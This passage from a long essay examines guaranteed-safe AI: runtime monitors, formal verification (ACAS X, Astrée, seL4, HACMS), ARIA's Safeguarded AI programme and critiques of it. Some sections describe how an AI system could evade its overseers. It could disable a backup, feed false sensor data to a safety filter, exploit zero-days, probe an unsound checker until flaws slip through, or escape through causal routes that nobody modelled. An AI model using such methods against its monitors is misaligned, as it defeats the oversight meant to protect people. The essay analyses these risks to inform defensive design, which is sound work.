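| Pilot follows the first advisory forever | about 196 billion | 86% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| A later advisory may correct the first | 648.6 billion | 98% | 0.04% | 1.9% |

These are shares of grid points, not of flights. The grid is finer where aircraft are close together, so the shares don't measure an accident rate.

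Most of the disagreements came from the simple model's assumption that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction, or none, to avoid disturbing pilots needlessly, and issues a stronger one later if necessary. When engineers turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, it resolved many of them with a later advisory. The 2016 paper therefore introduced a more permissive test, which checks whether a later advisory could still prevent the near collision. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration.

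Some disagreements revealed faults in the table. In one, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet a second. An intruder 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above is descending at 25 feet a second, and they are closing at 200 feet a second. If neither changes course, they will pass 560 feet apart vertically after 20 seconds. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys by slowing the climb at g/4 levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the aircraft pass 32 feet apart unless ACAS X changes its advice. Jeannin and colleagues report that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause of a similar case, and that the developers were correcting them. The developers had also found the fault in the first example through simulation, so finding it didn't require a proof.

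The simple model could not have produced the table, because it cannot weigh a small risk against a needless alert, but it could still find errors in the table. The team also proposed using it to check each advisory in flight and replace any that failed. Under the stricter test, ACAS X would have had to override the table at 7.6% of the points examined, mostly to give pilots alerts they didn't need. The permissive test, which adds a single later correction to the model, reduced this to 0.04% and removed nearly all the needless alerts.

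The comparison does not fully verify ACAS X. It tested only the grid points, but interpolation can lead the system to choose an advisory in the middle of a cell even if it chooses that advisory at none of the corners. The comparison also left out the adjustments the system makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

### When the assumptions fail

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The pilot complies within 5 seconds at g/4 or more (3 seconds and g/3 for a strengthened advisory) | The aircraft may leave the range of heights that the proof covers |
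| Before complying, the pilot accelerates up or down by at most g/3 | The same, with the error growing throughout the delay |
| The intruder keeps a constant speed and direction | A "safe" advisory may lead into the intruder |
| The pilot's aircraft does not turn | The time and distance at which the aircraft pass are wrong |
| The system has exact positions and speeds | The test may approve advice for a situation that doesn't exist |
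| There is one intruder, with no avoidance system of its own | Avoiding one aircraft may lead towards another, or both may move the same way |

In each case the proof stops applying, though a collision need not follow. Small violations can matter a great deal. If a pilot in level flight should climb but instead pushes the nose down at g/3 for the full five seconds, then recovers at g/4, the aircraft's lowest point is about 313 feet below where it started. With a delay of six seconds, the lowest point is about 451 feet below. The extra second adds about 138 feet, more than the 100 feet that defines a near collision.

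Engineers can allow for slower pilots by adjusting the proof's delay and acceleration parameters, but this leaves more points where no advisory passes even the permissive test. In the 2016 paper, the number of such points rises from 11.0 billion under the mildest assumptions to 14.2 billion under the harshest. No delay setting covers a pilot who follows other instructions instead of the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 collision over Überlingen to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control.

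The assumption about the intruder is even weaker. In the example above, "maintain your climb" passes the test if the pilot responds at once. But if the intruder immediately levels off at 600 feet, the pilot's aircraft will reach 594 feet after 18 seconds, when the two aircraft are only 400 feet apart horizontally. Levelling off is an ordinary manoeuvre, and the 2016 paper notes that aircraft at high vertical rates may be more likely to level off than to continue. The model makes cautious assumptions about the pilot but uses a single forecast for the intruder, so it is not a sound overapproximation of real traffic. Later work has relaxed this part of the model. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) covers more varied vertical motion, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats encounters as games.

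### Handing over while recovery is still possible

The permissive test checks whether the pilot can still get out of trouble. Engineers have built a general design on this idea, called runtime assurance, in which a monitor lets a complex controller act freely but hands control to a simple backup before the complex controller can take the system outside the region from which the backup can recover. The best-known form is the simplex architecture. Fighter jets already have a ground-avoidance system of this kind, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash.

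Suppose a neural network flies an aircraft that must stay above a minimum altitude. Once a second, the network may command a vertical acceleration of up to 20 feet per second squared, up or down. The backup only pulls up, at 20 feet per second squared, until the aircraft is level. An aircraft descending at *v* feet per second loses *v*²/40 feet during this maneuver, so it is recoverable if it is at least that far above the minimum altitude.

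The aircraft starts 500 feet above the minimum, descending at 100 feet a second, and the network commands the strongest possible downward push. The monitor predicts that one second later the aircraft will be 390 feet above the minimum and descending at 120 feet a second. Pulling up would then take 360 feet, so the monitor allows the command.

In the next second, the network's command is to keep descending at 120 feet a second. That would leave the aircraft 270 feet above the minimum, but the pull-up would still need 360 feet. The monitor blocks the command and starts the backup at once, and the aircraft levels off 30 feet above the minimum. A monitor that checked only the next position would have allowed the command, because that position is above the minimum, and the aircraft would have sunk 90 feet below the minimum during the pull-up.

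The monitor had to predict only one second of the network's command and at most six seconds of a fixed manoeuvre. It didn't need to know why the network was descending or what it would do in the third second, because it would check the next command in the same way. Each new measurement also restarted the forecast, so errors couldn't build up over a flight as they do in a long forecast of the Lorenz system. The check still depends on reasoning about the distant future, which is built into the formula *v*²/40 and the assumption that level flight is safe indefinitely. Engineers can do that reasoning once, for a simple controller, but they have to redo it if there is a mountain ahead.

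For most aircraft, the recoverable region has no formula this short, and some robot designers train a neural network to estimate it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that requires neither calculating the region nor trusting the backup controller. At each step, the backup controller generates a sequence of commands that begins with the complex controller's command and ends in a permanently safe state. A checker simulates the sequence and stores it if it is safe. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the aircraft follows the sequence stored earlier. By induction, the aircraft always has a safe sequence stored, however badly both controllers perform.

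In a simulation of 15 F-16s, neural networks flying without the checker caused a collision. With the checker, all the aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. The theorem assumes that the model is accurate, including the range of disturbances, and that the system starts with a safe plan. It doesn't guarantee useful work, because a checker that refuses every command satisfies it. The complex controller keeps control throughout only if its commands are always recoverable and the backup and checker find a safe plan whenever one exists.

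### Flight tests and simulations in 2026

The strongest recent evidence comes from flight tests of a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches an acceleration limit, an altitude limit or a geographical boundary. The filter kept the aircraft within these limits in all 14 test scenarios, over five flights, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. It is also meant to supervise AI controllers, but in these flights it supervised human pilots.

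Most work with learned controllers is still in simulation. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) combines a learned policy with a conventional controller to recover a simulated F-18 from dangerous attitudes. Its analysis treats the policy as an input of limited size, much like the push on the Lorenz system. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) uses 60 simulated runs to compare three ways of supervising a drone's autopilot, one of which filters out risky commands.

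The proofs also tend to cover less than the whole system. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a backup overrides a learned controller when a one-step prediction crosses a threshold. The designers set the threshold low enough for the backup to keep its full strength, but the proof covers only a linear approximation and commands within the actuators' limits.

*An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses learning for the recovery manoeuvre itself. Experts from the manufacturer judged the learned system better than classical methods in simulation. A learned backup may well perform better, but it is no longer simple enough to trust unless something like Mehmood and colleagues' checker examines every plan.

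### Harms that a backup cannot undo

Recoverability is a useful standard only if the backup can reverse whatever is going wrong. Some harms build up too slowly for the monitor to detect. If each manoeuvre strains the wings a little and the model doesn't include metal fatigue, every step will look recoverable until a wing fails. A series of commands can also be wrong even when each command is harmless. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulated driving that keeping the vehicle safe from moment to moment did not ensure it carried out its mission correctly when the high-level commands were faulty.

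Other harms are irreversible. If an AI system publishes a secret, restoring a backup cannot make it secret again. The monitor must judge whether each message is harmful before the system sends it, so it can no longer rely on the easier check of whether the harm can be undone.

The complex controller might also disable the backup. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware, so that a fault in one can't stop the other by crashing a shared operating system. Their proof assumes that the complex controller affects the aircraft only through its commands, so it doesn't cover a controller that can also rewrite the stored plan or drain the battery that the backup needs.

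Where a model has no proven error limit, Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on a monitor that switches to the backup when events differ from the model's predictions. Its example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's rubber as three imaginary springs. But the monitor tests only the parts of the model that ordinary operation uses. Suppose ice has weakened the pull-up in the example above from 20 to 15 feet per second squared. If the network has never pulled up hard, every prediction so far may have been correct. When the backup takes over with 390 feet left above the minimum, it needs 480 feet to stop the descent, so the aircraft sinks 90 feet below the minimum.

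### From aircraft to advanced AI

Ammann uses the simplex design to answer two criticisms of guaranteed safe AI. The first is that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short periods are enough if the gatekeeper can show, at least two time steps ahead, that a conservative backup could still recover. The second is that nobody can write down a complete definition of safety. Ammann replies that the gatekeeper only has to keep the system in states where the backup can take over, and that this requirement is easier to specify.

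This is a good answer for systems like an electrical grid, where operators can fall back on conventional control. It is less convincing for an AI system doing open-ended research or writing to people, because someone has to define the safe state and show that the system can always reach it. Switching the AI off stops further actions but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones.

Critics can also object that aircraft are an unusually easy case, since they obey known physics and don't look for gaps in the model. Andrew Dickson points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its software, not the landing. The ACAS X proofs do cover physical motion, which partly answers his point, but they depend on knowing how fast an aircraft can change its path. Nobody has a comparable limit for the consequences of a message or a piece of code.

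The pilots who tried to defeat the F-16's filter used only the controls, which the filter was built to supervise. A capable AI system might try other methods, such as exploiting a fault in the filter's software or feeding it false altitudes. To rule that out, designers need a complete list of the system's connections to the aircraft, which a better model of flight doesn't provide.

### A guard that relies on learned perception

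False altitudes could also arise by accident. A monitor needs the present state of the world as well as a model of how it changes, and the ACAS X comparison assumed perfect knowledge of positions and speeds. In practice, ACAS X gets these from sensors and from data that aircraft exchange. A self-driving car uses machine learning to infer its surroundings from camera images.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that dependence on learned perception undermines the guard. Engineers can build a guard that checks proposed driving actions by traditional methods, with strong evidence that it works correctly. But the guard checks them against a model of the road built by learned perception, and testing can cover only a fraction of the scenes the perception system may meet. If perception misses a pedestrian, even a perfect guard will approve driving through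 the spot where the pedestrian is standing. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that other researchers think testing and analysis can give some assurance for learned components.

Their first remedy is a guard with its own simple sensor, such as radar-based automatic emergency braking. Engineers can give strong assurance that it works in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The guard does nothing about other hazards. It may also brake when the car was about to steer around the obstacle, and cause a rear-end collision.

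They propose an intermediate safety system to make emergency braking rarer. It uses machine learning to build a different model of the scene. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the intermediate system might treat it as a possible hazard and change lanes early. Nobody can fully assure this layer, but it only has to reduce the number of emergencies. In the longer term, they want a perception system that constantly predicts its own sensor readings and corrects its model when the predictions are wrong.

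Their argument limits what the ACAS X study can show about simple world models. Given the aircraft's positions and speeds, a few lines of algebra were enough to check a table with hundreds of billions of entries. If a system has to infer positions and speeds from images, the guard needs either equally good perception or a task narrow enough that a radar can supply the measurements.

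## Software with unknown vulnerabilities: rejecting whatever cannot be shown safe

A guard for a self-driving car may have to guess where the pedestrians are. Software is easier in that respect, because a program follows exact rules and a checker can read all of its code. But nobody can try every input. Large programs nearly always contain flaws that their makers haven't found, and some of these let an attacker take over the computer. Security engineers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the defenders have had no days to fix it. An AI system that can find zero-days could use one to bypass any restriction the flawed program enforces.

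Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem with an early version of Dalrymple's plan, using a deliberately modest goal as his example. Suppose somebody wants a screen that shows which Python programs are running on their computer, and a guarantee that the AI system will not tamper with it. An action that exploits a zero-day could make the screen show a false list. Roger asked whether the world model must therefore contain every zero-day, or whether people must verify all the software and hardware. If people must, he asked whether verified computers would be about as cheap as ordinary ones, since Dalrymple had estimated that the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The alternative he saw was a simple model that returns "maybe a zero-day" whenever the AI system does anything the model doesn't explicitly cover.

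A defender of the plan answered that this alternative was closer to what the plan intends. During training, the gatekeeper would reject and penalise any action for which the world model could not rule out an exploit with high confidence. The AI system would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The defender admitted that the system must also be useful, since one that does nothing could meet the safety requirement, and that nobody knows how much useful work it can be required to do before this conflicts with safety.

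A gatekeeper has to recognise some safe code, and it can refuse the rest without finding out whether it is flawed. Every sound checker works this way, because computer scientists have proved that no program can correctly decide such questions for all other programs. Roger's example is behind the 2024 objection by the critic of Dalrymple and colleagues that a model unable to tell flawed code from safe code would let no code run. That is true only of a model that can't recognise any safe code. A gatekeeper's usefulness depends on whether the code it recognises as safe includes the code people need.

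### A flawed program and a safe action

Roger had first assumed that the guarantee would be about states, which here means computers with certain software on them. Showing that such a state is safe requires showing that the software has no exploitable flaw. During the exchange he accepted that the guarantee could be about actions instead. The gatekeeper then only has to show that a proposed action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, which seemed easier to him.

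Suppose a photo viewer reserves memory for rows of up to 10,000 pixels but doesn't check that each row fits. A file with longer rows overwrites other parts of memory, which an attacker can use to take control. Certifying the viewer requires considering every possible file, but a gatekeeper can certify the opening of a single photo by first opening it in an isolated copy of the viewer and monitoring every write to memory. A photo 4,000 pixels wide passes. One 12,000 pixels wide causes a write outside the reserved memory, so the gatekeeper blocks it, even if nobody knew about the flaw beforehand.

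This works because the gatekeeper only has to follow a single run of the program. It doesn't work if the action is to install the viewer, which will then open files nobody has seen yet, some of them chosen by attackers. Certifying the installation means certifying the program for every input. Judging actions therefore helps much less when an AI system writes software than when it operates software.

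Roger doubted that it would help enough even with the first. He guessed that no foreseeable formal method could prove interactions with a body of code safe with few enough false alarms to compete with ordinary practice, though he said he could be wrong. He also thought that computers were an easier case than proving that a sentence doesn't manipulate its reader.

### What refusal costs

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a program, of which 990 are safe and 10 contain a flaw. A sound checker passes only what it can prove safe, and it can do this for 5% of the safe changes. It passes about 50 changes and rejects all 10 flawed ones, along with about 940 safe ones.

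A refusal by this checker is almost no evidence that a change is flawed. Before the check, 1% of the changes were flawed, and among the refused changes the share is 10 in about 950, or 1.05%. Reviewing the refused changes by hand would be nearly as much work as reviewing every change. The 50 approved changes need no review, which may be very useful, but only if they include changes that somebody wanted. If the checker can prove the safety of only simple changes, such as renaming a variable, the gatekeeper is useless in practice.

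Meanwhile, a competitor who skips the check gets all 990 good changes at once, plus 10 flaws that may not cause trouble for years. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan similarly doubted that people would voluntarily accept a system that delivers 5% of the value of an unrestricted AI, and thought it would probably need worldwide enforcement.

But the 5% figure depends on the author as well as the checker. Two programs can do the same job while one is far easier to prove safe. For instance, a loop that runs at most 100 times is easier to check than one that runs until some condition holds. If the author learns to write code that is easier to check, and the checker then passes 90% of the safe changes, 891 of them get through and still none of the flawed ones do.

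Soundness matters a great deal because the author can try again after a refusal. If an unsound checker misses a given flawed change one time in a hundred, and the misses are independent, an author that rewrites the change 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting it past the checker. Training an AI system to satisfy that checker would partly train it to find the flaws the checker misses. If its model of the computer is right, a sound checker never accepts a flawed change, however many attempts the author makes.

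Programmers already write some software to suit a checker. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) lists several examples, including RockSalt, which examines machine code before a browser runs it and rejects any that might reach outside its own area of memory. Compilers have to lay the code out in a restricted form that the checker can follow, which allows the checker to be only 100 lines long. It has a 10,000-line proof of correctness and runs faster than Google's earlier checker. A program that passes may still be full of flaws, but an attacker who exploits them stays inside that area of memory. This is close to the simple model Roger had asked about, because it lets useful code run without needing a list of zero-days.

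At Facebook, a checker called Infer examined each proposed change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes, and programmers had to deal with its findings before the change could be accepted. Infer handled millions of lines of code but looked for only two kinds of error: attempts to use an object that doesn't exist and failures to release resources such as memory. Fisher and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the methods that handle the most code give the weakest guarantees.

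### How Astrée's designers removed its false alarms

The best record of the problems false alarms cause comes from Astrée, an analyser that French computer scientists developed on flight-control software from Airbus. It checks for operations that could fail at run time, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes its main test, a program of 132,000 lines.

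Astrée analyses the program without running it. For each variable, it calculates a set of values certain to include every value the variable can take, much as the engineers did for the inflow of the tank. Suppose that *x* lies between 0 and 10, and that the program sets *y* equal to *x* and then divides by *x* − *y* + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that keeps only a range for each variable will put *x* − *y* between −10 and 10. This gives the divisor a range of −9 to 11, which includes 0, so the analyser raises a false alarm. One remedy is to record relations between pairs of variables as well, in this case that *x* − *y* is 0.

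The designers started with a program that had run for ten years without an error of this sort. Their earlier analyser raised 1,200 alarms on it, which they could assume were false. They traced a sample of alarms back to the cause, added a new kind of relation or a more careful calculation to the analyser, and ran it again. A single improvement typically removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. In the end 11 remained, or as few as 3 on some versions of the program. A full analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC.

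The program has more than 100,000 operations that might fail, so even the original 1,200 alarms flagged only about 1% of them. But a gatekeeper that accepts only programs with no alarms would reject this one over a single alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that at a 5% alarm rate, proving by hand that the alarms were false would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

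Astrée's record suggests that a crude model of the code is not enough. Other analysers save effort by ignoring parts of a program or merging different paths through it, and Blanchet and colleagues found that this inevitably produced many false alarms. Astrée had to establish some 82,000 separate facts about the program's main loop, which fill a 4.5-megabyte text file. It found these facts automatically, but specialists first had to invent the kinds of fact it should look for, including one for the digital filters common in control software.

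The model of everything outside the program, by contrast, consists of little more than ranges for a few values from the hardware and a limit on how long the program runs. The designers could leave out the weather, the wings and the pilot because the specification covered only failures in the computation. This is a real example of Skalse's "narrow but deep" model. Its weakness is that the analysis can show that the program never divides by zero, but not that it flies the aircraft well.

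This program was not written for the checker, and the manufacturer's rules prevented the checker's designers from asking for any change to the code, so they adapted the checker instead. But the code was already unusually regular. A tool had generated most of it from control diagrams, and the code never requested new memory while running and used pointers in only one simple way. *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs* describes Astrée as tuned to particular classes of program, which lets it avoid false alarms while still finding every run-time error.

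The results are worse on less regular software. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports on running a related analyser on a large industrial program that performs several tasks at once. After much refinement, 2,136 alarms remained. Some came from linked lists, which the analyser could not represent, and others came from interactions between tasks. The developers had not yet traced the rest. They were still aiming for zero alarms, but explaining each one could require a long search through the code.

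### seL4 and the helicopter

The developers of seL4 took the opposite approach and designed the program together with its proof. seL4 is a microkernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the computer may do. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its correctness proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues report that design and programming took two person-years and the proof another eleven. The team spent nine more person-years improving its tools.

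With this effort, the team got a much stronger result than Astrée's. They proved that the code does what its specification requires for every possible input, which rules out whole classes of zero-day, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, that it can keep two sets of programs from influencing each other, and that the machine code matches the source code. So for this one small program, they answered Roger's harder question of whether the code contains a flaw, at least for flaws that would violate the specification.

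The US defence research agency DARPA then tested how far such proofs can protect a larger system. Its HACMS programme hired professional hackers, gave them the source code and documentation for several vehicles, and allowed them six weeks to break in remotely. At the start of the programme, they broke into every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight.

Researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, in languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that it discards every message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender. A quadcopter that discards every message would satisfy that requirement, so they also proved that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The hackers had another six weeks with the new version and could not break in.

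The next test is the most relevant to the dispute. The researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and divided each vehicle's mission computer into two compartments. One contained the verified critical code, and the other contained the camera program and Linux, an ordinary, unverified operating system. This time the hackers started with full control of the Linux compartment. During one flight, they destroyed the camera program. They couldn't get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

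Linux has millions of lines of code and surely contained unknown vulnerabilities, but the researchers didn't have to find any. In effect, they treated the whole Linux compartment as nondeterministic, allowing for every possible behaviour in it. The compartment could affect the flight only through the kernel, just as the pump and the power grid could affect the tank only through the pipe. The certifier needed to know the kernel's 10,000 lines in detail, but almost nothing about the software that ran on top of it.

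This design wouldn't give Roger his screen. If the Python programs run under Linux, Linux also supplies the list of what is running, and an attacker who controls Linux can falsify it. To guarantee that the list is accurate, engineers would have to verify much more of the operating system or move the programs onto a much simpler one. His example is harder to certify than keeping a helicopter in the air during an attack, though it sounds more modest, because the harm happens inside the unverified part.

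The results also depend on assumptions. DARPA excluded physical access and assumed the hardware was correct, so the tests leave out attacks through physical effects in the processor. Jamming could still stop messages from arriving. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the source code. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they found bugs even in CompCert, but the bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, they had found none of the errors in the middle part of CompCert, which the proof did cover, that they found in the middle part of every other compiler.

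Fisher and colleagues' first piece of advice is to avoid verifying existing code. Programmers who know that they will have to produce a proof can choose designs that make it easier, instead of having to work out afterwards why finished code should be correct. This supports the defender's reply to Roger, although it concerns human programmers rather than an AI system. But it also means that the method does little for the enormous amount of software already in use, except to put it in compartments.

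Verification still takes a lot of labour. At seL4's rate, the proof for a program of a million lines would take 1,100 person-years, and more if the parts depend on one another. CompCert took less, at three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof together, partly because its specification is short. A compiled program has to behave as its source does, whereas nobody can state concisely what makes a microkernel correct. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann concedes that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones the agenda needs and take a great deal of labour to build, but answers that AI will do the labour.

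### When AI systems write the code and the proof

AI systems write code quickly. In his May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists on its own, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That is more code than seL4 contains, but it came without a proof. Ammann says that people's ability to verify software has not kept up with how fast AI systems write it, and that AI's growing skill at cyberattacks makes the gap more urgent.

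How much verified code AI systems can write is less clear. Ammann's precedent for proofs that withstand determined attack is still HACMS, whose proofs were produced without modern AI. ARIA evidently regarded the question as open. According to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the agency put out a call for proposals, which closed in July 2026, asking which security-critical systems teams could verify with the latest AI and formal methods. It offered money both for building such systems and for attacking them.

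Proofs will probably come to require less human work. An AI system could write a proof equivalent to seL4's 480,000 lines, and a small checker would reject any mistake in it. The system could also keep redesigning the program until a proof went through, without further human effort. People would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and Ammann expects these to become the main things they have to trust. The reduction in work should therefore be largest for programs like compilers, where a sentence or two defines success, and smaller for programs like microkernels.

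Better AI attackers don't weaken a correct proof, because they can't find a buffer overflow in code that has none. They do increase the danger from everything the proof doesn't cover, including the Linux compartment, the hardware and any requirement missing from the specification. So a verified kernel doesn't have to improve as attackers do, but the list of ways around it may need to become more complete.

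### ARIA's change of course

The thesis belongs to Safeguarded AI, the largest practical attempt to build what Dalrymple and colleagues describe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched the £59 million programme with Dalrymple as its director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

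In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general AI systems would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants. The May 2026 thesis moves the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

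ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, though it let the existing ones finish. It turned first to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA adds that the pace of progress has disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

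None of these reasons is a finding about world models, and ARIA doesn't report that coarse models were too weak or that a gatekeeper refused too much. A gatekeeper protects people from an AI system only if the system's owner agrees to use one, and the programme has become less confident that owners will. A firewall works without the attacker's consent. It also needs a much smaller model, because its designers have to describe only which messages may pass, not what an AI system might do to the world. Dalrymple's own aim has shifted in a similar direction. The summary accompanying *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, describes formal tools as a way for well-behaved AI systems to prove things to each other and join forces against rogue ones.

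But the change affects what evidence the programme will produce. The cancelled projects on physical systems might have supplied the interesting case that the 2024 critic had asked for, one that conventional tools can't handle. A verified firewall won't be such a case, even if AI systems write every line of it. Such a firewall would show that proofs have become cheap, which would answer much of Roger's worry about cost.

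The new tools may also give people a way to test the defender's claim about training. ARIA plans to release them freely, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train their models to write code with proofs attached. He points out that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. Companies that do this could measure how much of a model's useful code passes a sound checker before and after the training. They could then replace the hypothetical 5% in the example above with a measured figure.

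ARIA still hopes to extend the method to electrical grids, medical devices and supply chains. For epidemics, climate and the economy, where scientists disagree about what causes what, the thesis more cautiously suggests that the goal may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". That shift may well improve the science, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a gatekeeper could not rely on it for a sound bound.

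## Wi-Fi, processors and evolved circuits: effects the models left out

The hackers in the helicopter test could reach the flight controls only through a kernel that the researchers had modelled in detail. If there had been another route, the proofs would not have protected against it. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect a very capable AI system to find such routes, including some that people would not recognise if they saw them.

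The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in several entries for Arbital, an online reference site. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a chess novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board because the novice cannot foresee its moves. The program is still containable in the room, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

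A worse case is *strong uncontainability*, in which an agent has strategies that run through "causal domains you can't currently model". Someone from the 10th century, asked how people of the 20th might cool a house, could suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, and they couldn't work out what one does even from an exact blueprint, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

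Some bounds still hold under that definition. The limit on the Lorenz system, for instance, applies no matter how clever the controller is. The danger comes from strategies that go outside the modelled domain.

Suppose a 10th-century landlord has to stop a 20th-century guest from cooling the house. He can search the guest's luggage and confiscate everything he doesn't recognise, which stops the air conditioner even though he doesn't understand it. A list of forbidden methods would fail because he can't list a method he has never heard of. But by confiscating everything unfamiliar, he also loses whatever good the guest's antibiotics might have done, and the search works only if the luggage is the only way to bring things in.

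Yudkowsky thinks that such complete searches are rarely possible. *Rich domain* gives two conditions for calling a domain rich relative to human intelligence: people cannot search all its best strategies, and its known mechanics "do not permit us to easily place absolute bounds" on what can happen. The second condition conflicts with the case for coarse models. *Real is rich* claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows. A player in a real chess game can annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or switch the pieces when nobody is looking, and none of these appears in the rules of chess. *Real is rich* proposes at least a one-in-three chance that any given superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are extremely restricted. It offers this number to make "almost all" precise and does not derive it from data.

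The entries also allow for exceptions. *Strong uncontainability* says that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemists know the rules and where they come from. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds that a pebble thrown on Earth does pull on the moon, but that no AI system could plausibly use the effect. So Yudkowsky accepts that absolute bounds exist, but doubts that engineers can reliably tell when they have one.

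### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's objection applies even to AI systems that aren't especially clever. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that mathematicians can prove things about systems of symbols, but that the physical world is not such a system. He expects, at best, guarantees about "rough approximations" of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

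He uses Mars missions to show how much this can leave out. About half of them have failed, and by one analysis software accounted for around 20% of the risk, so proofs that removed every software error would still leave about 80% of it. Self-driving car makers have invested millions in safety and use formal methods, but none of them sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

Dickson also thinks the required models are out of reach. He says that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, one would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biology this way would require something like a thousand years of progress.

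This part of the critique, like the 2024 critic's argument, assumes a guarantee needs an exact forecast. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that the proposals he attacks address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Answering that question doesn't require simulating a body.

Dickson's argument about checking the physical machine is harder to answer. Suppose a machine comes with a valid proof that it cannot do harm. The buyer still has to know that the proof describes this particular machine, with these transistors, no hidden backdoor and no manufacturing defect. Checking would mean taking the machine apart, and even that may not be enough. A user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot check at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems will always need intensive, continuous inspection. He accepts that AI will help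 find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it will help people write the models and specifications.

### A Wi-Fi proof that stayed true

Wi-Fi security shows how an attack can succeed despite a correct proof when the model is too small. Most Wi-Fi networks use the WPA2 standard, in which each connection begins with a four-way handshake, an exchange of four messages that lets a device and a router agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005, and for years nobody knew of a better attack than guessing the password. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to break the handshake without the password.

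WPA2 encrypts each message using the key and a counter that goes up by one every time, and the encryption is safe only if no counter value is used twice with the same key. When a device installs a key, it resets the counter. The standard let devices install the same key more than once, so counter values could repeat, and an eavesdropper could then decrypt messages. A device can even reinstall a key by accident, when radio noise destroys part of the handshake and the router repeats a message.

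The attack did not contradict the proofs. They established that the key stays secret and that the device and the router are who they claim to be, and both remained true during the attack. When Vanhoef presented the work, he pointed out that researchers had separately proved the handshake and the encryption secure. But the model of the handshake left out the moment when the device installs the key, which links the handshake to the encryption.

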